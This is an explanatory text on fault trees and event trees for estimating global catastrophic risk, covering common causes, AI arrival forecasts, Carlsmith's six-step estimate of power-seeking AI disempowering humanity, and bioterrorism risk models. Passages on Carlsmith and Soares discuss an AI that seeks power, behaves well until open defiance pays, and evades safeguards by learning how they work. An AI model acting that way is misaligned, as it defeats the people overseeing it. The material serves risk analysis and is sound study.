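The calculation for the ten routes also assumed that they were independent. If they all had one cause and always happened together, the total would be 5%, not 40%. A common cause therefore lowers the probability at an OR gate but raises it at an AND gate, as in the water heater example. The second effect is more dangerous because safeguards usually appear under AND gates.

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Slovic and colleagues explain that the designers meant the systems to be independent but did not keep their electrical cables apart. If the systems had been independent and each had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of all five failing together would have been one in 100,000.

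Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the **beta-factor model**. Beta (β) is the fraction of each safeguard's failures that it shares with the others. Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.1. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. If a fifth of each one's failures are shared, β is 0.2 and the probability is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264.

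In 10,000 trials, each safeguard fails 1,000 times. Both fail in the 200 trials with a shared failure. Each also has 800 failures of its own, and these coincide by chance in about 64 trials. That makes about 264 joint failures, compared with 100 if the safeguards were independent.

Adding safeguards does little to protect against shared failures. A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the probability that all fail from 0.026 to 0.021, whereas the formula for independent events would give 0.001. Halving β to 0.1 would help more, reducing the probability that both of the original safeguards fail to 0.018. Engineers can reduce β by using different designs, suppliers and locations for the safeguards.

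In social catastrophes, the common cause is often a pressure on many people or institutions at once. Beard and his co-authors write that global catastrophes tend to combine a precipitating event, a collapse that spreads the damage worldwide and a failure to take adequate steps against it. One cause can contribute to all three. For instance, a government in a deep recession might cut spending on laboratory inspections, disease surveillance and hospitals. A dangerous virus would then be more likely to escape, less likely to be noticed early and harder to treat. In ASI-PATH, the fault tree for artificial superintelligence, competition could similarly hurry developers into neglecting both containment and research on safe goals.

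A safeguard can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

An analyst who knows about a common cause can include it in the tree as a basic event. In the Browns Ferry case, "fire in the shared cables" would be an input to an OR gate, next to the combination of five separate failures. One of the minimal cut sets would then contain only the fire, so engineers would see immediately that it could cause the top event by itself. This works well for a fire that disables everything, but a Bayesian network is better for a cause such as a recession or hard water, which makes several failures more likely without making any of them certain.

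Estimating β requires records of safeguards failing together, which do not exist for institutions that try to prevent global catastrophes. Analysts can still calculate the worst case. In the example tree, misuse or an accident has a probability of 0.28 if the technology exists. At worst, the safeguards fail in every such case, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.28, or 11.2%, twice the original answer. Common causes matter most when a tree multiplies small probabilities. For two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, the worst case is ten times the answer for independent safeguards.

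### Events that are a matter of degree

Each event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or does not. This works better for a fuse than for a treaty, which countries can obey to different degrees.

Suppose an attacker has to get past two independent safeguards, each of which stops 99% of attempts. One attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If budget cuts weaken both safeguards so that each stops 90%, one attempt in 100 succeeds. Neither safeguard has failed in the ordinary sense, but an attempt is now a hundred times as likely to succeed. With 1,000 attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from one a decade to ten a year.

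Differences of degree also matter in reactor models. *Multi-hazard probabilistic safety assessments using Bayesian networks* (Mohan, van Gelder and colleagues, 2026) models a nuclear power plant threatened by floods and earthquakes. Changing how stressed the operators were, or how much time they had to respond, altered the probability of the top event by up to 77%.

The usual remedy is to define several levels, such as "the safeguard is weakened" and "the safeguard fails completely". These events cannot both happen, so the analyst must add their probabilities instead of using the OR formula for independent events. More levels also mean more judgements. Going from two levels to three raises the number of combinations for ten events from 1,024 to 59,049.

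### Vague top events

The top event in a fault tree can be too vague. For example, "civilisation collapses" leaves open whether losing all electricity for a year would be enough, and whether half the population would have to die. People who define collapse differently will draw different trees, and they may disagree about its probability only because their definitions differ.

Beard and co-authors found this problem in the literature on existential risk. Some of the studies they reviewed estimate the probability of human extinction, others estimate the probability of a lesser catastrophe, and others do not specifically consider how severe the event would be.

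A useful test of an event's definition is whether somebody who watched the whole period could say for certain if the event had happened. "At least 10% of the world's population dies from one pandemic within five years, before 2100" passes the test if the death counts are reliable. But such a precise definition excludes cases that people also care about, such as a pandemic that kills 9%. Analysts can draw separate trees for several thresholds, but some bad outcomes have no obvious threshold. For example, if humans gradually handed more decisions to AI systems, there might be no particular day on which they lost control.

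### Time and order

Even a precise tree can give the wrong answer if it leaves out when events happen. Suppose two safeguards will each break down once in the next ten years, at random times, and each takes a month to repair. If the basic events are "the safeguard breaks down during the decade", both have a probability of 1, and so does the output of the AND gate. But the probability that both are ever broken at the same time is only about 1.7%.

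A fault tree can also miss a danger if it ignores the order of events. Suppose that a dangerous technology and a safeguard against it will both arrive at random times in the next 30 years. There is a 50% chance that the technology will arrive first, and in those cases the world will wait ten years on average for the safeguard. A tree that records only whether each has arrived by the end of the period would show no danger, because both will exist by then.

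**Dynamic fault trees** have extra gates to deal with these problems. The output of a priority-AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur in a particular order. A spare gate represents a backup that takes over when the main part fails. A functional-dependency gate makes several parts fail when a single trigger occurs, which is one way to include a common cause. Repairable fault trees allow parts to return to service, so analysts can compare repair strategies.

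These trees are harder to calculate because the Boolean algebra used for ordinary trees is not sufficient when the order of failures matters (Budde, 2022). Some methods instead explore every state the system could be in, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Ten events, for example, can happen in 3,628,800 different orders. Remedies are also difficult to combine. Mohan and colleagues note that the extensions of fault trees for time, dependence and uncertainty often each need their own version of the method.

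For catastrophe models, the larger obstacle is that an expert must estimate the probability of each event at each point in time, not just over the whole period. If a technology does not exist yet, someone must first estimate when it will arrive.

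## How does an event tree work forward from today's technology?

An analyst can include a technology's arrival date in a risk model by drawing an event tree that starts in the present and branches into possible futures. In the fault tree example, a new technology had a 40% chance of existing within the period, and its safeguards had a 50% chance of failing. An event tree can split these figures by whether the technology arrives early or late in the period.

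### Drawing and calculating the tree

The analyst chooses a starting point, then asks a series of questions about what happens next. Here the questions are when the technology arrives and whether the safeguards fail. Each question has a branch for each possible answer, and the answers must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1.

```
Today
├─ Technology arrives early (0.2)
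│  ├─ Safeguards fail (0.8)     0.16
│  └─ Safeguards work (0.2)     0.04
├─ Technology arrives late (0.2)
│  ├─ Safeguards fail (0.2)     0.04
│  └─ Safeguards work (0.8)     0.16
└─ Not in the period (0.6)      0.60
```

The safeguards are more likely to fail if the technology arrives early, because people have had less time to prepare. Every branch probability is conditional on the path so far, so the same question can have different probabilities in different parts of the tree. The probability of a whole path is

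P(path) = P(first branch) × P(second branch given the first) × P(third branch given the first two) × …

Early arrival with failed safeguards therefore has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and late arrival with failed safeguards has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, which here is 0.20. This sum is exact because, unlike minimal cut sets, two paths can never occur together.

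The fault tree gives the same answer, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The event tree also shows that early arrival accounts for four fifths of this probability, although early and late arrival are equally likely.

### Accident trees and technology trees

Most event trees trace the course of an accident, as in the reactor study. Borrelli considers them most effective for systems with several safeguards, and tells analysts to recommend design changes if the risk of a path is unacceptable. In a **technology event tree**, the branches represent whether, when and in what order technologies and safeguards arrive.

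An accident can happen many times, so the analyst multiplies each path's probability by the accident's frequency. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and one break in 100 melts the core, there is one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years. A technology tree doesn't need this step because it starts from the present, which is certain. However, the tree goes out of date.

Barrett and Baum use two event trees for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first covers whether ASI is possible and has a single fork, with probability pT that it is and 1 − pT that it is not. The second covers the date of a breakthrough and has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100.

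Suppose the probability that ASI is possible, pT, is 0.9, and that if it is possible, each of the 86 years has a 1% chance of being the year of the breakthrough. Multiplying the two gives each year's branch a probability of 0.009, and the 86 branches add up to 0.774. The remaining 0.226 is the probability of no breakthrough by 2100, made up of a 0.1 probability that ASI is impossible and a 0.126 probability that it is possible but takes longer.

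Barrett and Baum warn that if someone who knows nothing about the date of a breakthrough gives every branch the same probability, the result depends on the structure of the model. Equal probabilities imply a 99% chance of a breakthrough by 2100 if the model has 86 yearly branches and one for "not by 2100", but a 50% chance if it has only two branches, "by 2100" and "not by 2100".

### Estimating when a technology will arrive

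Barrett and Baum distinguish two routes to ASI, "grind" and "insight". Grind is gradual progress from repeatedly applying established techniques, as when manufacturers make computer chips cheaper or researchers scan brains in finer detail. Insight is an intellectual breakthrough that brings fast progress, such as a new algorithm that runs on existing hardware. For grind, the analyst may also need to forecast the price, since a technology that only a few governments can afford poses a different risk from one that thousands of companies can buy.

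Grind usually produces a trend that analysts can extrapolate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) do this for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that AI makes them twice as fast.

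In the simplest model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the update, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take about 44 months, until spring 2030.

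Trends can also level off. Barrett and Baum cite a debate between Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil about whether to project trends with straight lines, often fitted to the logarithm of performance, or with S-shaped logistic curves. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, so early data may not show which is right.

An insight has no such trend, so the analyst needs a probability distribution for how long it will take. The simplest assumption is a constant chance per year. Barrett and Baum also mention two distributions that others have proposed for AI. Steve Rayhawk and colleagues used a lognormal distribution for the years until brain imaging is good enough to build a partly brain-like AI. In this distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Benja Fallenstein suggested a Pareto distribution, which makes very long waits more likely than a lognormal does, for the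 arrival of ASI.

The choice of distribution matters even if the median is the same. All three distributions below have a median of 20 years. The lognormal distribution gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 10 and 40 years. Under the Pareto distribution, the probability that the technology has not arrived after t years is 20/(20 + t).

| Distribution | Chance of arrival in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10, if none in the first 10 | Chance in the next 10, if none in the first 40 |
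|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Lognormal | 16% | 41% | 41% |
| Pareto | 33% | 25% | 14% |

If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is constant and known, the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait should be. Under this Pareto distribution, the expected remaining wait grows with the time already waited. Such a distribution can arise when the yearly chance is constant but unknown, because each year without a breakthrough suggests that the chance is low.

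Both long-tailed distributions also make distant dates hard to predict precisely. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, if an Automated Coder starts to look further away, the forecasters may become less confident about the date because the uncertainty then covers more years.

### The race with safeguards

Barrett and Baum describe the risk from ASI as a race. They assume that if ASI arrives before the measures needed to make it safe, it will cause a catastrophe. This is stricter than their fault tree, in which humans, other AIs or something else might still deter an ASI with unsafe goals. To calculate the chance of losing the race, an analyst considers each year t in which the technology might arrive:

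P(technology arrives first) = sum over all years t of P(arrival in year t) × P(safeguards not ready, given arrival in year t)

The example does this with two periods instead of separate years. The second factor is harder to estimate. Barrett and Baum write that several models forecast the arrival of ASI but that models of safety measures are less well formulated.

They consider three kinds of policy, which affect different parts of the tree. Regulation would delay the technology, but it could be costly, hold back harmless research and push risky projects into countries without such rules. Security agencies could sabotage dangerous projects, as the Stuxnet virus reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme. This could also delay the technology, but it might make project leaders more determined and give them a reason to hide. Funding safety research could get the safeguards ready sooner, but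 researchers disagree about which safeguards would work, and some may take longer to develop than ASI itself.

Suppose regulation in the example moves half the probability of early arrival to late arrival. The probability that the technology arrives and the safeguards fail then drops from 0.20 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14. Safety research would have the same effect if it reduced the chance that the safeguards fail after early arrival from 0.8 to 0.5, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 is also 0.14.

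### Updating as time passes

Suppose the early part of the period ends and the technology has not arrived. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the 200 with early arrival drop out. That leaves 800, of which 200 have late arrival and 600 have none. The probability of late arrival is now

0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25,

up from 0.2, and the probability of no arrival in the period is 0.75, up from 0.6.

The risk has still fallen. The chance that the technology arrives during the period has dropped from 40% to 25%. The probability that it arrives and the safeguards fail has dropped from 0.20 to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, because the most dangerous branch has been ruled out.

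The tree with yearly branches works the same way. Eleven of its 86 years had passed without a breakthrough by the end of 2025. With the same invented numbers, this raises the probability of a breakthrough in each remaining year from 0.9% to about 1.0% and lowers the probability that ASI is possible from 90% to 88.9%. If no breakthrough came by the end of 2100, the probability that ASI is possible would fall to 56%.

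These calculations use only the fact that the technology has not arrived, but an analyst will usually have other evidence too. Suppose somebody builds a promising prototype in the early period, and this is twice as likely if the technology will arrive late as if it won't arrive at all. The odds of late arrival then double from 1:3 to 2:3, raising its probability from 25% to 40%.

The evidence can also be that something did not happen. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought it plausible that AI progress in 2025 would be unusually fast. When it was not, the forecaster lowered the probability of fully automated AI research in the following years (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

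Forecasters may soon have to reverse such changes. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) during 2025, then moved them earlier in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, in about three months, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

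### Starting the tree again in late 2026

An analyst restarting Barrett and Baum's tree from the present has to remove the years that have passed and find new probabilities for the rest. Recent forecasts are available, but they differ widely and are not all about the same thing.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

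The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the analyst must multiply these percentages by 0.8. This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although combining medians from separate questions may not reproduce any one expert's view. The differences between these cumulative figures give the probabilities of the tree's branches. If the period ends in 2050 and "early" means by 2039, the probabilities are 0.2 for early, 0.2 for late and 0.6 for not in the period, as in the example.

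Six members of the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
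| Other requirements | Commercially available, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and most panellists agree that it exists | None stated |
| Condition | None, after multiplying by 0.8 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Probability | 20% by 2039 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard for AI's ability than the Forecasting Research Institute does and still expects AI to meet it sooner, so the required ability does not explain the gap between the forecasts. The institute's other requirements explain some of it. They could delay the forecast date if a company kept such an AI for its own use or if the AI were too expensive, and the panel might also take years to agree. A discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, describes an error involving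 a question that the panel's own answers were meant to settle. The institute revised its report.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so the tree needs a separate fork for whether one happens. Suppose a slowdown has a 30% chance and would rule out arrival before 2028. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

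The forecasters also had different evidence. After the institute's survey, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

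They then updated the model much as one updates an event tree. The model simulates many possible futures, each like one path through the tree, and they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Its median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The method is sound if the model is right, but an observation to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusions.

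Others accept the evidence but expect somewhat slower progress. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He had expected METR to find something like this and thinks some people are now overreacting.

Forecasters' past accuracy gives some reason to doubt the later dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For example, the institute's survey asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before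 the survey closed. These were short-term forecasts, though, and someone who underestimated 18 months of progress could still be right that AI will take decades to master every occupation.

An analyst can run the tree once with each forecast, instead of averaging the two, to see how much the result depends on the choice of forecast. With the institute's figures, the probability that the technology arrives by 2050 and the safeguards fail is 0.20, as in the example. With the AI Futures Project's figures, arrival before 2028 alone contributes between 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 and 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to that probability, if there is no slowdown.

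Even these figures may be too low, because the 0.8 applied to arrival at any time up to 2039. Safeguards would have had far less time to develop by 2027, and Lifland and colleagues believe that AI companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. The analyst should therefore split the early branch at 2028 and give each part its own estimate of the chance that safeguards fail.

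## What goes wrong in an event tree?

An event tree multiplies the probabilities along each path, so small errors in them compound over a long path. If each of six steps has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole path is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each has a probability of 0.7, it is only 12%. An expert may be unable to say whether a step's probability is 0.7 or 0.9, but over six steps the difference changes the result by a factor of more than four.

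### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital.

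Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this kind of error the **multiple-stage fallacy**. He thinks it has three main causes.

One is that people do not fully condition on the earlier steps. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.4. Seen from the start, his chance of passing any particular stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is

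0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

which is seven times as high as 0.5⁶. After four successes he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a 2% forecast and a 75% market price can both come from someone who began with 50% at every stage. The candidate's strength is a common cause, like the hard water that damaged both the thermostat and the valve.

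Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Arbital suggests that people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see it happen. The article allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the outset. His mistake was to assume that Trump would still have only even odds at the fifth stage after winning the first four.

The second cause is that people avoid very high probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a step a probability of 80%, and the analyst then splits it into three smaller steps. To be consistent, the expert must give each about 93%. If the expert says 80% each time, the combined probability falls to 51%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding steps.

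The third cause is that people overlook other routes to the outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning altogether. He called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would fail assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. However, he admitted that an early version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

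Kaufman argues that breaking a forecast into steps makes people think each one through and helps counter the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go better than they do. He says businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the shares who get past each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. This is a weak argument for catastrophe models, though, because a business can count the people at each step.

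A better argument is that people who don't multiply make the opposite error. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the **conjunction fallacy**, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. When told about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason.

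Extra detail makes a story easier to believe, but each added step can only make it less probable. People therefore tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid story when they judge it as a whole. If they instead multiply many moderate probabilities, they tend to underestimate it. Arbital warns that a long chain of such probabilities can sound more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy, so knowing about the first error may make the second worse.

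### Carlsmith's six steps

Both errors matter for a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, and other researchers later built a model on it in the program Analytica. The report is about "APS" systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

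| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
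| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument is an event tree with six forks. It follows only one branch at each, but he explains what might happen on the others. At the second fork, for instance, collections of specialised programs might do the work without any APS system. At the fourth, people might respond to smaller failures in time. At the fifth, they might still regain control, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused.

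Catastrophe is also possible on some branches that the argument leaves out. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his 5% a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

He acknowledges that the estimate is unstable. With low and high values for each step, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Setting the first two steps to 100% gives only 9.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about routes outside the six steps.

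Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it with a three-step version, which also gave about 5%. He deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement between them is not an independent check.

### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. With n steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares also gave his own numbers for the three-step version.

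| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares then tried the six-step version and got 69%, so adding steps lowered even his own answer. He suspected he had not conditioned enough.

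An attraction to 50% cannot explain why Carlsmith and Soares disagree so much, because it would have made Carlsmith's second and third numbers, which are below 50%, too high. The three-step version is useful here because it shows that most of the disagreement is about the last step, where Soares's number is almost five times Carlsmith's. Much of the disagreement concerns AI and politics rather than arithmetic. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a useful warning is unlikely. He also thinks people would ignore one, as he believes they have ignored the lesson of COVID-19 about dangerous virus research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller disasters, such as the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions.

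Carlsmith's estimate may still fail to condition later steps on earlier ones. Soares argues that if the first steps of an argument come true, its author was probably right about more than those steps, so the later ones should get much higher probabilities. Carlsmith agreed in principle. He saw no causal link between, say, how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, but if the same thinkers predicted both early arrival and great difficulty, being right about the first would be some evidence that they are right about the second.

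Soares also proposed listing what survival requires instead of what catastrophe requires. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful about safety. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Moderate probabilities thus produce a low or a high estimate of the risk, depending on whether the analyst lists the conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

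Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly need all three. If humanity still had a 30% chance without all three, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. He thinks some events do require many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Whether or not analysts multiply probabilities, they have to judge how many separate conditions an outcome has.

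Carlsmith's draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and put the risk of disaster by 2070 at 5%. One reader objected that this means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by then. Each step's probability looks cautious, but multiplying them produces a confident forecast. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by a dozen people, whose own estimates ranged from far below 1% to Soares's 77%.

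### Adversaries who choose

Probabilities are especially hard to justify when a step is an opponent's decision. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the expected number of deaths from attacks with them. Its event trees had 17 stages, which included the target, the agent, how the attackers would make and spread it, and whether the authorities would stop them. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including those that represented the terrorists' decisions.

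A committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the assessment at the department's request. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the 2008 review, objects that terrorists have goals and can watch and react to what the government does, whereas natural disasters happen at random. In this model, the probability that terrorists would choose an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than anyone had thought. The committee wanted such probabilities to be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs.

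Suppose that an attack on a stadium would kill 1,000 people and an attack on a station would kill 600. Experts think terrorists would choose the stadium with probability 0.8, so an attack would kill 920 people on average. The government then protects the stadium so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the event tree keeps the same probabilities, the average falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200. But terrorists who can see the new defences would attack the station and kill 600.

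This can lead the government to choose the wrong policy. Suppose it could instead divide the money so that an attack on either place would kill 500. Protecting only the stadium looks better in the event tree, with 200 deaths against 500, but if the terrorists can choose their target, dividing the money is better, with 500 deaths against 600.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, compares the assessment to an imaginary one made before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aeroplanes as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This comparison is less convincing than the committee's main objection, which is that the probabilities do not change when the defences do. Any one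 detailed scenario should have a small probability, and an event tree can still show a large total risk when the analyst adds up all the scenarios.

#### Models in which the attacker decides

Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives. The first is a decision tree, in which some forks represent choices and the analyst assumes that each decision-maker takes the branch that best serves their own goals. The analyst assigns probabilities only to events outside anyone's control, such as whether a stolen culture survives. The second is a three-level model, in which the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The third is a game-theoretic model with random consequences, which represents how much the results of the same attack can vary.

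All three require the analyst to know a lot about the attacker. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the difficulty with game theory is finding out what adversaries know, want and have. In a newer method, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst assigns probabilities to an opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, then calculates how likely each action is. This can take a lot of computing. The method may work for a nuclear threat from North Korea, but it would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists.

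Researchers can at least compare such models with real events. The National Academies describe a case in which researchers modelled the Philippine government and a terrorist group on the island of Mindanao, with advice from the US and Philippine armies. The researchers simulated three years of decisions by both sides and compared the results with what had happened.

Assuming that attackers choose well also exaggerates the risk if real attackers are badly informed or incompetent. The 2008 committee accepted this and described the result as a conservative estimate. It also recommended removing the stage for how often terrorists attempt an attack. The remaining tree can show which defences work best against an attack, but it can't give the probability of an attack, which anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe needs.

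DHS replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. It kept the method, and the National Academies reported in 2023 that DHS analysts use event trees for nuclear terrorism.

The objection also applies to Carlsmith's argument. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. Such a system might behave well for years after its release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. The chance that it evades a safeguard may depend on what it knows about the safeguard, and a fixed probability of 40% or 65% does not account for this.

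### Too many branches

Carlsmith's tree has only seven paths, because each "no" ends the path. If every path continued through all six questions, there would be 2⁶ = 64. The bioterrorism assessment had 17 stages and up to 28 branches at a fork, so in theory it allowed about a billion paths. Many ended early, for example because the police caught the terrorists, but the largest tree for a single agent still had 192,928 scenarios. The stage for concentrating the agent could depend on so many earlier answers that it alone might need 72,576 probabilities.

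Nobody can check that many judgements one by one, so mistakes are easy to miss. The committee found a mistake in the stage for repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ and a failure ends the series, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9, this is 10, but the assessment's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, the contractor produced a new formula, which gave 91.

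The experts gave a range for each probability, and the computer drew 500 sets of values from these ranges. The committee showed that this was unnecessary because the averages were enough. If an expert thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the analyst can use 20%. But this shortcut fails if the same uncertainty affects two steps on a path. If the two probabilities are equally likely to be both 10% or both 30%, the chance of passing both steps is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 5%, not 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

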